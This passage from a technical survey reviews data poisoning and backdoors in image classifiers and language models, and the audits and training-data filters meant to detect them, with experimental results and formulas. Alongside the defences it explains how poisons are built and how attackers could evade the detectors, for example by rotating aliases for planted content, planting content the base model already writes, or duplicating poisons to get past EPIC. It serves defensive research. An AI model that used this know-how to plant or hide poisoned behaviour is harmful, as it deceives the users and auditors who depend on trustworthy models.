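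Evasion may also be easier without a trigger. Fares and Nandakumar tried to get a poisoned network past their own test by using adversarial training, which teaches a network to label adversarially altered images correctly. The attack then succeeded substantially less often. A trigger is a small change meant to alter the label, while adversarial training teaches the network to keep the label despite small changes. Adversarial poisoning avoids this conflict because it does not rely on a small change to the input. Berta and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, while adding pictures from an outside class under a false label. These networks gave the infected label to outside pictures about as reliably as they gave correct labels to ordinary ones.

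Berta and colleagues tested DFTND, another perturbation-based detector, on CIFAR-10 networks poisoned without triggers. DFTND compares the smallest change that pushes one image to a label with the change that pushes all images to that label. In a backdoored network the two changes should be similar, because both use the shortcut that the trigger created. DFTND classified every poisoned network as clean, and its highest score was 14, below its threshold of 100.

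### Comparison with a pool of matched networks

Berta and colleagues propose their own detector for a different situation, in which a consumer authority orders a model from a company that trains networks for customers. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, but suspects that the company might secretly add examples. Berta and colleagues call the result of such additions a "semantic backdoor". In their experiments, the company adds unmodified pictures from an outside class to the training examples for one label, as Guo and colleagues did with aeroplanes, so the attack is adversarial poisoning by the definition used here.

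The authority trains 14 clean networks using the agreed recipe, which differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. It also trains 14 poisoned networks, each with pictures from a different randomly chosen outside class added under a randomly chosen label. For CIFAR-10, the outside pictures come from one of the 20 broad groups of classes in CIFAR-100, a related collection, and make up about 5% of the training set. The authority does not need to guess the company's target, because its poisoned networks only help to set a threshold.

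To compare two networks, the authority gives both the same images. Each network returns a vector of scores, one per label, before it converts them to probabilities. The authority calculates one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors for each image, and takes the standard deviation over all images as the distance $d$. The suspicion score of a network $\theta$ is its median distance from the clean networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$:

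$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{med}_i \; d(\theta, \theta_i)$$

The authority chooses the threshold that best separates the clean and poisoned networks in its pool. As a measure of success, Berta and colleagues use

$$J = \text{share of poisoned networks detected} + \text{share of clean networks passed} - 1$$

The score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. With 14 networks of each kind, each error lowers the score by 1/14, so 0.86 means two errors among 28 networks. The threshold for testing each network is set on the other 27. The table compares the paper's method with older detectors on networks with ordinary training and with mild adversarial training.

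| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Distance on adversarial examples | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Distance on images built to reach the poisoned region | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
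| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| SCALE-UP, best version | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| EX-RAY, best version | not tested | not tested | 0.21 | 0.21 |

K-Arm searches for a small trigger and, like other detectors of its kind, finds none. SCALE-UP checks whether predictions stay the same when an image's brightness changes. Its figures make it look better than it would be in practice, because its threshold was the best possible one for the pool. ModelDiff, which comes from research on stolen models, measures how much each network's output changes when an image is made adversarial, then compares the pattern of changes between networks. Its results suggest that responses to perturbation contain information about triggerless poisoning, provided the defender compares them with those of matched clean networks. DFTND applies a fixed threshold to the suspect network alone and misses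 the poisoning.

More surprisingly, ordinary test images work well for detecting poisoning. The poisoned networks were as accurate on them as the clean ones, but their scores differed enough to distinguish the two. Learning to group flowers with ships seems to change how a network represents ships, and perhaps other things, even where its answers stay the same. A defender with closely matched reference models may therefore be able to detect poisoning without finding the poisoned region.

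Berta and colleagues also searched for poisoned regions, using a method related to PoisHygiene's. They start from a training picture and construct a feature representation that points in a different direction but still gets the same label from the suspect network. A second network then generates an image with approximately that representation. On these datasets, the constructed images never worked better than ordinary test images. They still recommend using constructed images and asking the company for an adversarially trained model. One reason to prefer constructed images is that a company that knows the test images could train a poisoned network to imitate clean ones on them, but would find it harder to anticipate images that the authority builds from the finished network.

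The method also worked on other architectures. With test images, it made no errors on a wide ResNet or a vision transformer and two on a ConvNeXt. It used only 28 networks, far fewer than detectors that train a classifier on over 1,000. But with only 14 clean networks, even a perfect result is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to 19%.

This accuracy depends on the authority knowing exactly how the model should have been trained. Someone who downloads a network from a public repository does not know the exact data or training procedure, and any difference in either would also increase the distance. PoisHygiene is meant for that person. It allows reference models with other architectures and training examples, though this leads to false alarms on harder datasets. Both methods have been tested only on attacks that added a whole class of images, so neither study shows what happens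 when an attacker alters a few dozen images to change one prediction.

PoisHygiene also lacks independent confirmation. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists the paper by Guo and colleagues as a 2020 preprint. Neither Fares and Nandakumar nor Berta and colleagues included the method in their comparisons. The 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Berta and colleagues trained would make a suitable test, since half of them contain the kind of poisoning that PoisHygiene is meant to detect. The clean half would give a better estimate of its false positive rate.

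## Signs of poisoning in the behaviour of language models

A defender can examine a classifier's labels one by one, as PoisHygiene does, but a language model has no fixed list of outputs to check because it can answer any request with any text. An auditor has to find both the task the attacker targeted and the content the attacker planted there. For example, if an attacker has made a model mention one country in poems on unrelated subjects, an auditor who suspects the poem-writing task still has to notice that the country keeps appearing, and an auditor who suspects the country still has to find the kind of request that produces it.

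### How well task-level poisoning hides

Sun and colleagues built *PoisonForge* to measure such attacks. A typical training set contains 1,000 benign examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples all come from a 21st task, such as writing a poem from a title, and every response mentions an animal, place, person or year chosen by the attacker. GPT-4o wrote these responses, a second language model rated how naturally the mention fitted in, and the researchers kept the best of up to three attempts.

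In tests of 16 versions of the attack on 12 open-weight models, the planted content appeared in an average of 38.8% of responses on the poem task. With the version that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12. On other tasks, the content appeared in 0.47% of responses. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by one percentage point on average, so a developer who relied on those tests would not notice the attack.

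Mentioning the entity five times in each poisoned response, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate. Longer responses were harder to poison, with average success falling from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 words. An attacker can also plant a category, such as years, instead of one entity. Planting years as a category worked better than planting one fixed year. The ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the trained models wrote 39 different years on average. An auditor who looks only for one recurring year may therefore miss the attack.

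Success also depends on how the victim trains the model. The attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, compared with 4.7% when training changed every weight. But training every weight does not reliably prevent the attacks. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues trained every weight of 72 models, using 50 or 100 poisoned examples for each. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the target task. None of the 36 attacks at the lower learning rate succeeded, but 16 of the 36 at twice that rate did.

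### Finding the task

Localize-and-Detect compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. The auditor starts with 141 tasks that call for free text, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model generates a continuation of up to 64 tokens for each prompt. The auditor then gives the prompt and this continuation to both models and records the probabilities they assign to the next token at every position. Both models receive identical text, so any difference in these probabilities comes from fine-tuning.

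Let $p(w)$ be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to token $w$ at some position, and $q(w)$ the probability that the base model gives it. The audit measures the difference between them by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{m(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{m(w)},\qquad m(w)=\frac{p(w)+q(w)}{2}$$

The divergence is zero where the models agree and reaches its maximum of 0.69 (with natural logarithms) where they have no likely token in common. Suppose the base model gives "Guatemala" a probability of 1% and the fine-tuned model gives it 60%. If all other tokens count as a single outcome, the divergence is 0.25.

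A task's score is the average divergence over all positions and prompts, so a jump of 0.25 at one of 64 positions adds only 0.004. In the experiments, the target task typically scored 0.229 with the fewest poisoned examples and 0.275 with the most, so the two models must have differed at many positions, not only where the planted word would go.

Benign fine-tuning also causes such differences. The main experiment used 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which varied in the target task (a short verse, a line of dialogue or a long story), the kind of entity, the form of the planted content and the number of poisoned examples (10, 30 or 50). The target task scored highest in only 12 of them. In the other 96, the highest score went to one of two question-writing tasks, both of which also ranked in the top three on all eight clean models tested. The developers had trained the models on only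 one of these two tasks.

A high rank is therefore no evidence of poisoning, but it narrows the search. The target task ranked in the top three for 73 of the 108 models, including 49 of the 53 successful attacks. The audit examines each model's top three tasks more closely.

### Finding the planted content

On each shortlisted task, both models answer every prompt three times, which gives up to 90 responses per model. The audit looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses. It discards any string that the base model ever wrote on that task, and keeps the others only if they contain a meaningful word that appears in neither the prompt nor the base model's responses. If a remaining string appears in at least 60% of the responses, or 54 out of 90, the audit flags the model and reports the task and the string. Because the audit looks for the attacker's content,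 it can work on models in which a search for a trigger finds nothing.

One poisoned model had learned to mention Guatemala in its verses. The word appeared in 87% of its responses and in none of the base model's, so the search found it. Another poisoned model mentioned birds in 92% of its verses. The search missed this attack because the base model also writes verses about birds, which led the search to discard the word.

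The complete audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and a wrong task for one. Among the 53 models where the attack succeeded, it identified the right task for 45. It flagged one of 30 clean models. Both halves of the method help keep false alarms low. Without the comparison with the base model, the string search flagged tasks on 28 of the 30 clean models. When Sun and colleagues ran the search on all 141 tasks instead of three, it flagged 21 of the clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones, because each extra task is another chance for a harmless phrase to cross the threshold.

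The detection rate for successful attacks is high partly because the search uses the same threshold as the definition of success. An attack counts as successful if the planted content appears in 60% of responses, and the search flags any new string that appears in 60% of responses. Of the 38 successful attacks with a fixed word or sentence, 35 planted a word that neither the base model nor the prompts had used. The search found all 35, which was guaranteed once it had the right task.

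The audit identified only 11 of the 55 weaker attacks. Some of these could still serve an attacker's purpose. For example, a company might only need to secretly plant its name in a third of a chatbot's recommendations, and the audit would pass that model. Lowering the threshold to 50% helped somewhat. The audit then named the right task for 65 models instead of 56, and still flagged only one of the 30 clean models.

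Results on planted categories also depend on the attacker being careless. The search caught 17 of the 36 category attacks when it had the right task, but in 12 of those 17, no member of the category reached the threshold. The search instead detected other words, such as "shiny", that the poisoned responses happened to repeat. An attacker who varied the wording of the examples might avoid detection.

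### What an alarm means when poisoning is rare

An auditor who screens many models needs to know how likely a flagged model is to be poisoned. This depends on how common poisoning is. If $\pi$ is the share of models that carry a successful attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged model is poisoned is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 models, of which 1% carry a successful attack and the rest are clean. At a detection rate of 45/53, the audit flags about 85 of the 100 poisoned models. At a false positive rate of 1/30, it also flags 330 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about one in five of the 415 flagged models is poisoned. If 10% of the models were poisoned, that share would rise to about three in four.

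One false alarm among 30 models gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 17.2%. The rate may also vary between model families, because the false alarm came from one of nine clean Qwen models, whereas the detection rate comes from Llama models. The table holds the number of detected models at 85 and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
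|---|---|---|
| 0.08%, the lower limit | 8 | 91% |
| 1 in 30, all clean models in the main set | 330 | 20% |
| 1 in 9, clean Qwen models | 1,100 | 7% |
| 17.2%, the upper limit | 1,700 | 5% |

The actual rate could be higher than 1 in 30, because Sun and colleagues added two of the filters after looking at false alarms on these same clean models. But the finished audit flagged none of six clean models they trained later. They also ran the audit three times on 48 more clean Llama models, each tuned on a different task, and it flagged one, two and one of them.

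Running the audit again would not remove most of these errors. The audit falsely flagged the Qwen model in all three runs because the model kept writing "make sure" when summarising dialogues. It also falsely flagged one of the Llama models every time because that model used the word "record". Both models had picked up the wording from benign training examples.

A person can dismiss some of these alarms by reading the reported string, since "make sure" is unremarkable in a summary, while Guatemala would be odd in most poems. The audit is therefore more useful than one would expect from the one-in-five figure. But the string is not always so clear. For the 72 models with a fixed word or sentence, the audit's first suggestion was exactly the planted content in only 12 cases, and its longer list included it in 25.

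A clean result is more informative. In the example, about 15 of the 9,585 models that pass are poisoned, or one in 640. This figure excludes attacks too weak to meet the 60% standard.

### Where the audit stops working

The auditor must be able to query the base model, which rules out auditing a model whose developer has not disclosed what it was built on. The auditor also needs the fine-tuned model's token probabilities for text that the base model generated, and some commercial services don't supply them.

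The target must also be one of the candidate tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed it from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. It flagged the other eight because their planted content had leaked into other tasks. In 23 of the 108 models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of the responses on some task other than the target. An average such as the 0.47% in *PoisonForge* can hide such leaks, because it hardly changes if only one or two tasks are affected.

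Even with the target on the list, the results depend heavily on how the developer trained the model and what the attacker chose to poison:

| Test | Models for which the audit named the right task |
|---|---|
| Main Llama models | 56 of 108 |
| Qwen models with the same settings | 61 of 108 |
| Llama, 20 benign training tasks | 8 of 12 |
| Llama, 40 benign training tasks | 2 of 12 |
| Llama, 100 benign training tasks | 1 of 12 |
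| Llama, ordinary chat data instead of benign tasks | 8 of 12 |
| Main Llama models, reworded instructions | 34 of 108 |
| Llama and Qwen, two other target tasks | 1 of 16 |

The drop in correct reports at 40 and 100 benign tasks is the most worrying for practical use, because most of these attacks still succeeded. The extra tasks changed the model's output enough to push the target out of the top three. A shortlist of ten tasks brought the number of correct reports back to eight at both sizes. But with 20 benign tasks, the longer shortlist lowered that number from eight to six and led to a clean model being flagged. The auditor doesn't know how many tasks the developer used, so they can't choose the right length in advance.

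Rewording the instructions weakened the attacks as well as the audit. Planted content appeared less often in the responses, and only 36 attacks still counted as successful. The audit found 25 of them. On the two other target tasks, summarising in very few words and explaining health claims, six of the 16 attacks succeeded. The target ranked in the top three for only one model.

The audit worked better when training changed all the weights. It identified the right task for 15 of the 16 successful attacks among the 72 fully trained models, and for all 22 in a further set. The figure of 45 in 53 is therefore a fair guide for models like those in the main tests, but it is weak evidence about an arbitrary model from a public repository.

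### Attackers who know how it works

An attacker can try to avoid repeating any one string. Sun and colleagues trained 12 models on planted content expressed through several alternative strings that had no words in common. For six of the models, the training responses also surrounded the strings with phrases typical of the base model. Only two of the 12 attacks still succeeded when any of the alternatives counted as the planted content. The audit caught both, one of them by a margin of four responses in 90.

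Two attacks are too few to show that the audit resists this kind of evasion, and the attackers in this test did not know its final rules. In an earlier test, the attacker rotated the planted content through five aliases. Two of the three models still met the 60% standard when any alias counted, and the audit missed one of those two. That model's most frequent string was still "1997", but it appeared in 42% of responses instead of 92%.

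An attacker can also plant something that the base model already writes on the target task. The search missed two of the three successful "birds" attacks on the verse task for this reason. Some attacks, such as a shift in sentiment or insecure code, may leave no recurring string to find. Sun and colleagues suggest grouping strings by meaning, which might connect five names for the same thing but would be less useful against a change of tone.

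### Tests on two earlier attacks

Sun and colleagues also tested the ranking on two published attacks. One of them, virtual prompt injection (Yan and colleagues, 2024), poisons instruction-tuning data so that the model responds to one kind of request, such as requests for Python code, as if the attacker had added an instruction. The ranking put the poisoned kind first in all four comparisons with 47 kinds of request and in six of the seven comparisons with 14 kinds. In the remaining comparison, the poisoned kind came sixth. The same kind of request never came first in eight comparisons between clean models.

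Concept-ROT (Grimes et al., 2025) ties the attacker's chosen behaviour to a concept such as physics. The attacker edits the model's weights directly, so this is not data poisoning, but the result looks similar to an auditor who has only the finished model. The ranking placed the target concept in the top three of 33 for seven of the eight edited models.

Both tests were easier than an audit of an unknown fine-tuned model. For virtual prompt injection, the reference was a clean model that had also been instruction-tuned, so most of the effects of benign training cancelled out. For Concept-ROT, the reference was the same model immediately before the edit. In the main experiment, by contrast, the target had to stand out from the changes caused by 1,000 benign examples. The tests on the two published attacks also covered only the ranking, so they don't show whether the string search would detect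 what the attackers had planted.

### Reading the change from activations

An auditor who has the weights can compare the models' activations instead of their outputs, but this worked less well in tests by Sun and colleagues. They gave the base and fine-tuned models the same text, averaged each model's final-layer activations for each task, and measured the angle between the two averages. Ranking tasks by this angle put the target task in the top three for 25 of the 108 models. Using activations from the last attention layer did so for 29, and using token probabilities did so for 73. The activation tests used fewer prompts, but token probabilities still succeeded for 66 models with the same prompts.

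Activations worked far better when each model's change was compared instead with the average change in clean fine-tuned models. The target then ranked in the top three for all 108 models. But this comparison requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, and an auditor who doesn't know which task the attacker chose is unlikely to have one.

A perfect ranking would also not prove poisoning. Sun and colleagues trained three pairs of models on the same requests, one model in each pair with poisoned responses and the other with the original responses. With clean references, the attention-layer comparison ranked the task first in both models of every pair, so it identified the task the models were trained on, whether or not the responses were poisoned.

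Token probabilities distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one in two of the three pairs. In one pair, the task ranked 10th in the poisoned model and 38th in the clean one. In another, it ranked 37th in the poisoned model and 63rd in the clean one. In the remaining pair, it ranked third in both.

The researchers also tested whether a response containing planted content looks unusual inside the model. Across 9,720 responses from poisoned models, a response with the content looked more unusual than one without it about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance.

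*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes a more hopeful claim in its title. Such traces could help an auditor work out what a model was fine-tuned on. They would not by themselves distinguish poisoning from benign tuning, which can also be narrow, as when a developer trains a model only on medical letters. Task-level poisoning may not be narrow at all. In *PoisonForge*, the ten poisoned examples come with 1,000 benign ones from 20 tasks, so an auditor would have to distinguish any trace of the poison from the traces of the benign examples.

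In the three matched pairs, which test the question directly, the activations did not separate poisoned models from clean ones. Three pairs is a small sample, and the measures were simple averages that may have hidden a difference confined to a few positions or directions. A more precise method might do better, but showing this would require a comparison with clean models tuned on the same task.

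### Sensitivity in summarisers

Thota and Nilizadeh propose an audit for models that summarise documents. It needs neither the base model nor a list of tasks. The auditor makes small changes to a document's first three sentences that should not affect its meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, paraphrasing a sentence or swapping a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet. In one of their examples, changing one letter in "silicon" makes the summary leave out the sentence that announced the main discovery.

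Let $E$ be the share of opening sentences that the summaries omit when the documents are unaltered, and $E'$ the share they omit after the changes. The model's sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{E' - E}{E}$$

If a model normally omits 10% of the opening sentences and omits 40% after the changes, its sensitivity is 3. Clean models also had an average sensitivity of 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among models with 10% of their training data poisoned, the average was 8.2 when the attack reversed the sentiment of summaries and 8.7 when it added toxic language. With half the data poisoned, the averages were between 10.4 and 10.9.

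Their stated rule flags a model whose score is at least two standard deviations above the clean average, a threshold of 6.0. Their results instead use a threshold of 7.5, which is three standard deviations above the average. They report that the audit caught every poisoned model and flagged no clean one at that threshold, across nine models and six datasets.

The published averages do not fully support perfect detection. The lowest average for poisoned models is 8.2, only 0.7 above the threshold of 7.5. If individual poisoned models varied as much as clean ones, and their scores followed a normal distribution, about a third of the models in that group would fall below the threshold. Perfect detection requires them to vary much less. The paper is also inconsistent about the adaptive attacks. Its introduction gives a detection rate of 95% to 98%, while its results section reports that the audit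 caught every model in at least one of these tests.

The formula may also exaggerate the difference. $E'$ cannot exceed 100%, so a model can score 8.2 only if it normally omits less than 11% of the opening sentences. Suppose a clean model omits 20% before the changes and 80% after them, while a poisoned one goes from 8% to 80%. Their scores are 3 and 9, even though both omit the same share after the changes. A high score can therefore mean that a model omits unusually few opening sentences when the documents are unaltered.

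Thota and Nilizadeh argue that poisoning strengthens summarisers' tendency to favour the start of a document. They also found that poisoned models copied more from their sources instead of rephrasing them. But one of their tests complicates this explanation, because changes to sentences in the middle and at the end of documents gave an average score of 8.2, close to the 8.5 for changes at the beginning. The poisoned summarisers seem to have been fragile in general, not only in how they handled opening sentences.

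There is little reason to treat reliance on opening sentences as a general sign of poisoning, because the measure makes sense only when a good response should include what the opening of the input says. When a model writes a poem from a title or a function from a one-line request, the input has no opening sentences to include or leave out. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that the approach may extend to question answering and dialogue, but they tested only summarisers.

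Their attacks were also much broader than the ones that are hardest to find. Reversing the sentiment of summaries in a tenth of the training data can change how a model treats documents on any subject. A model poisoned to disparage one company might summarise everything else normally, and would then get an ordinary score on ordinary test documents. Conversely, an unpoisoned model could become just as sensitive to changes in a document's first few sentences if a developer fine-tuned it on honest summaries that mostly copy those sentences.

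## Finding the poisoned examples in the training data

A defender who has the training set can look for the poison and remove it before or during training. Clean-label poisons have correct labels and look ordinary, so a filter has to rely on how a network processes them. Researchers have built filters that examine an example's neighbours in feature space, its average activations, its gradient, or its influence on a particular prediction. All but the last rely on a fixed set of labels, so they suit classifiers better than models that generate text.

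### Neighbours in feature space

A feature-collision poison lies among examples of another class in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use this to filter training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their filter passes the training set through a network and finds each example's *k* nearest neighbours by feature representation. It removes the example if another label is more common among those neighbours than the example's own.

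Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a certain frog "ship" and has altered two ship pictures so that they lie next to it in feature space. With *k* = 3, the neighbours of each poison are the other poison and two clean frogs. "Frog" wins by two votes to one, so the filter drops the poison. If the attacker places four poisons there instead, the three neighbours of each may be the other three poisons, and the filter keeps them all. Raising *k* to 9 solves this, because at most three of each poison's nine neighbours are poisons and the rest are frogs.

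Peri and colleagues say *k* should be more than twice the number of poisons. Because the defender doesn't know that number, Peri and colleagues recommend a *k* between one and two times the size of the largest class. A much larger *k* brings in pictures from other classes and makes the filter discard clean data. The vote also needs enough clean frog pictures. When frogs were less than 70% as common as the other classes, the filter let more attacks through, but copying the frog pictures until the classes were equal in size made it nearly perfect again.

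On CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. In a second experiment, each attack hid five Convex Polytope poisons in a fine-tuning set of about 500 images. Across 102 such attacks, the filter removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. Polytope poisons need not individually lie close to the target, but in these tests they still lay among images of the target's class. The polytope attacks were already fragile, since removing a random 10% of the images stopped a third of them.

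The networks that supplied the features had already been trained on up to 48,000 clean pictures from the same collection. A developer who trains from scratch on untrusted data has no such network. Peri and colleagues also warn that the filter may work less well if poisons don't cluster in feature space as these did.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested the nearest-neighbour filter on networks trained from scratch on gradient-matching poisons. It reduced the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%. When the feature extractor is fixed, an attacker can defeat the filter by adding enough poisons to outnumber the clean pictures near them. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, let the attacker poison 14% of a fine-tuning set with 50 pictures per class, or about 70 poisons. If these are packed tightly around the 50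 clean pictures of one class, the clean pictures cannot outvote them at any value of *k*. In this setting, the Bullseye Polytope attack got past the filter 66% of the time on average.

### Distance from a class's typical statistics

De Gaspari and colleagues propose a filter that doesn't depend on how many poisons surround an example. They reason that, to work, a poison must resemble the target's class throughout the network, not only in the last layer.

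This measure uses the batch normalisation layers found in many image networks. These layers treat an image as a set of channels, each recording how strongly one feature appears at each position, and rescale each channel by its mean and variance. For every image, the defender records the means and variances at each of these layers in a pretrained network, and the resulting list is the image's characteristic vector. The defender then computes the same statistics over all the images with a given label, poisons included, to get a typical vector for that label.

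Let $\mu_i(x)$ and $\sigma_i^2(x)$ be the channel means and variances of image $x$ at layer $i$, and $\mu_i(X_y)$ and $\sigma_i^2(X_y)$ those of all images labelled $y$. The distance between the image and the label is

$$d(x,y)=\sum_i \gamma_i\Big[\rho\,\big(1-\cos(\mu_i(x),\mu_i(X_y))\big)+(1-\rho)\big(1-\cos(\sigma_i^2(x),\sigma_i^2(X_y))\big)\Big]$$

where $\gamma_i$ sets the weight of each layer and $\rho$ the balance between means and variances. The filter drops any image that is closer to another label than to its own. A picture labelled "ship" with a distance of 0.30 from the ships and 0.22 from the frogs would go.

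To test the filter, De Gaspari and colleagues pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained a new last layer on the 500 fine-tuning images. The attacker could change each pixel value by 10 to 30 out of 255. The tests included only sets of poisons that succeeded without a defence. The table gives averages over four architectures. Networks trained on clean data alone were 89.6% accurate.

| Attack | Deep k-NN: attack success | Deep k-NN: accuracy | Spectral signatures: attack success | Spectral signatures: accuracy | Characteristic vectors: attack success | Characteristic vectors: accuracy |
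|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% | 89.5% | 2.9% | 85.1% | 2.9% | 89.6% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66.1% | 87.4% | 55.4% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 89.6% |
| Gradient matching | 47.7% | 87.4% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 4.0% | 89.6% |

The filter also worked when the network had been pretrained on a different but similar set of images, with at most 4.4% of attacks succeeding. De Gaspari and colleagues found that the filter missed few poisoned examples, and that most of those would not have harmed the network.

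The filter catches gradient matching when only the network's last layer is trained. An example's gradient is then its feature representation multiplied by the network's errors on it, so poisons that match the target's gradient largely have to match its features too. In a network trained from scratch, poisons can match the gradient through the other layers, which is why Geiping and colleagues found them spread through feature space much like clean images. De Gaspari and colleagues limit their method to transfer learning and leave training from scratch to future work.

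All these experiments also used only ships as the base class and frogs as the target class. These are easy to tell apart, and a cat altered to resemble a dog might not move as clearly from the typical cat vector towards the typical dog vector. An attacker who knows the filter could add $d(x,y)$ to the quantity minimised when making the poisons, to keep them close to their own class while still causing the target to be misclassified. This would probably weaken the poisons, but the main experiments don't include such an attack, so the results don't show by how much.

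### Isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues observe that most poisons in a training set may do nothing. They took 500 poisons made by gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, and tried different combinations to find the smallest subset that made the attack succeed by itself. By this measure, only 8% of the poisons were effective when they trained a network from scratch, but about 90% were effective in transfer learning.

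One proposed explanation for why most poisons fail is that the attacker can change each picture only slightly. A gradient has as many components as the network has weights, and for most pictures no small change brings the gradient close to that of the mislabelled target. In transfer learning there are far fewer components to match, so more poisons succeed. During training, the gradients of the effective poisons move away from those of their own class. Because each poison starts from a different picture, its gradient approaches the target's along a different path. The effective poisons therefore don't stay close to one another either, and each becomes isolated.

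Their method, EPIC, removes isolated examples while the network trains:

1. Train on all the data for a few passes, so that the gradients become informative.
2. Within each class, choose a fixed number of medoids. These are actual training examples, chosen so that the total distance from every example's gradient to that of its nearest medoid is as small as possible.
3. Assign each example to its nearest medoid, and drop every medoid that has no example but itself.
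4. Continue training on what is left and repeat every few passes.

To save time, EPIC uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input instead of the full gradient. Suppose a class has six examples whose gradients, each reduced to a single number, are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 3.1 and 7.0. With three medoids, the best choice groups the first three examples together, the next two together, and the last alone, so EPIC drops the last. With five medoids, four examples would be alone, and EPIC would discard clean data along with the poison. The number of medoids therefore affects how much clean data is lost.

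Simpler rules, which dropped the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, removed more clean data and missed many effective poisoned examples, some of which lay well inside a class.

The main test used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 from the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, each with 500 gradient-matching poisons. The table shows results for networks trained from scratch with 200 passes through the data.

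| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC, medoids 10% of the data | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, medoids 30% of the data | 0.7% | 87.1% |

Training with EPIC took about as long as ordinary training, because dropping examples shortens the rest of training. In transfer learning, EPIC cut the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 86% to 1% without lowering accuracy. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 instead of 8, the gradient matching attack succeeded in 90% of 20 trials without a defence and in 10% with EPIC at its mildest setting.

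Spectral signatures and activation clustering need the poisons to form a separate group, so it is surprising how well they did here. They may have helped by accident, because both remove part of a class even when they misjudge which part is poisoned. If only about 40 of 500 poisons matter, removing some of those 40 may be enough to stop the attack. In De Gaspari and colleagues' tests, where poisons made up more than half of one class, spectral signatures stopped fewer than half of the stronger attacks and lowered accuracy by over 20 points.

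EPIC also did poorly in those tests. No attack succeeded, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% at its mildest settings and as low as 16% at its strictest. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference from Yang and colleagues' results to the transfer-learning set-up. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which the feature extractor had already been trained on, while De Gaspari and colleagues used a small, separate set. The small size probably matters too, since a class of 50 pictures has few examples to spare. Yang and colleagues prove that EPIC keeps the training loss close to what it would be on the full data, provided the discarded examples contribute little to the gradient, but their theorem does not guarantee that EPIC discards the poisons.

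An attacker who knows about EPIC would want effective poisons whose gradients stay close together. Yang and colleagues discuss this attack but don't test it. They argue that making the gradients of several poisons follow the same path through training would take too much computation. An attacker who can add pictures as well as alter them may need less computation, because they could add two nearly identical copies of each effective poison. The copies should have nearly identical gradients, so when one becomes a medoid, the other should fall in its cluster and EPIC should keep both. A check for duplicates would catch exact copies, but the attacker can add a little noise to each.

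### Influence on a single prediction

The three filters above judge a training example by the company it keeps. If the defender has a misclassified input, such as the stop sign that the network labelled "speed limit", they can ask which training examples produced that answer. Influence functions estimate how the network's loss on the input would change if one example had been left out of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the version that Koh and Liang proposed in 2017:

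$$I(z_i,z_t)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is a training example with its label, and $z_t$ is the target with the label that the network gave it. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. At the end of training, the gradients of all $n$ examples cancel out. Removing one example leaves the others out of balance by this amount, divided by $n$.
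- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse therefore gives the distance the weights would have to move before the gradients cancel again.
- $\nabla_\theta\ell(z_t)$ turns this movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the target.

A positive influence means that the network would be less sure of the wrong label without the example. For example, a network might have one weight, 100 training examples, a gradient of −0.6 on a poison and −0.5 on the target, and a Hessian of 0.2. The poison's influence is then (1/100) × (−0.5) × (1/0.2) × (−0.6), or 0.015. If the loss curved ten times as sharply, removing the poison would move the weight only a tenth as far, and the influence would be 0.0015.

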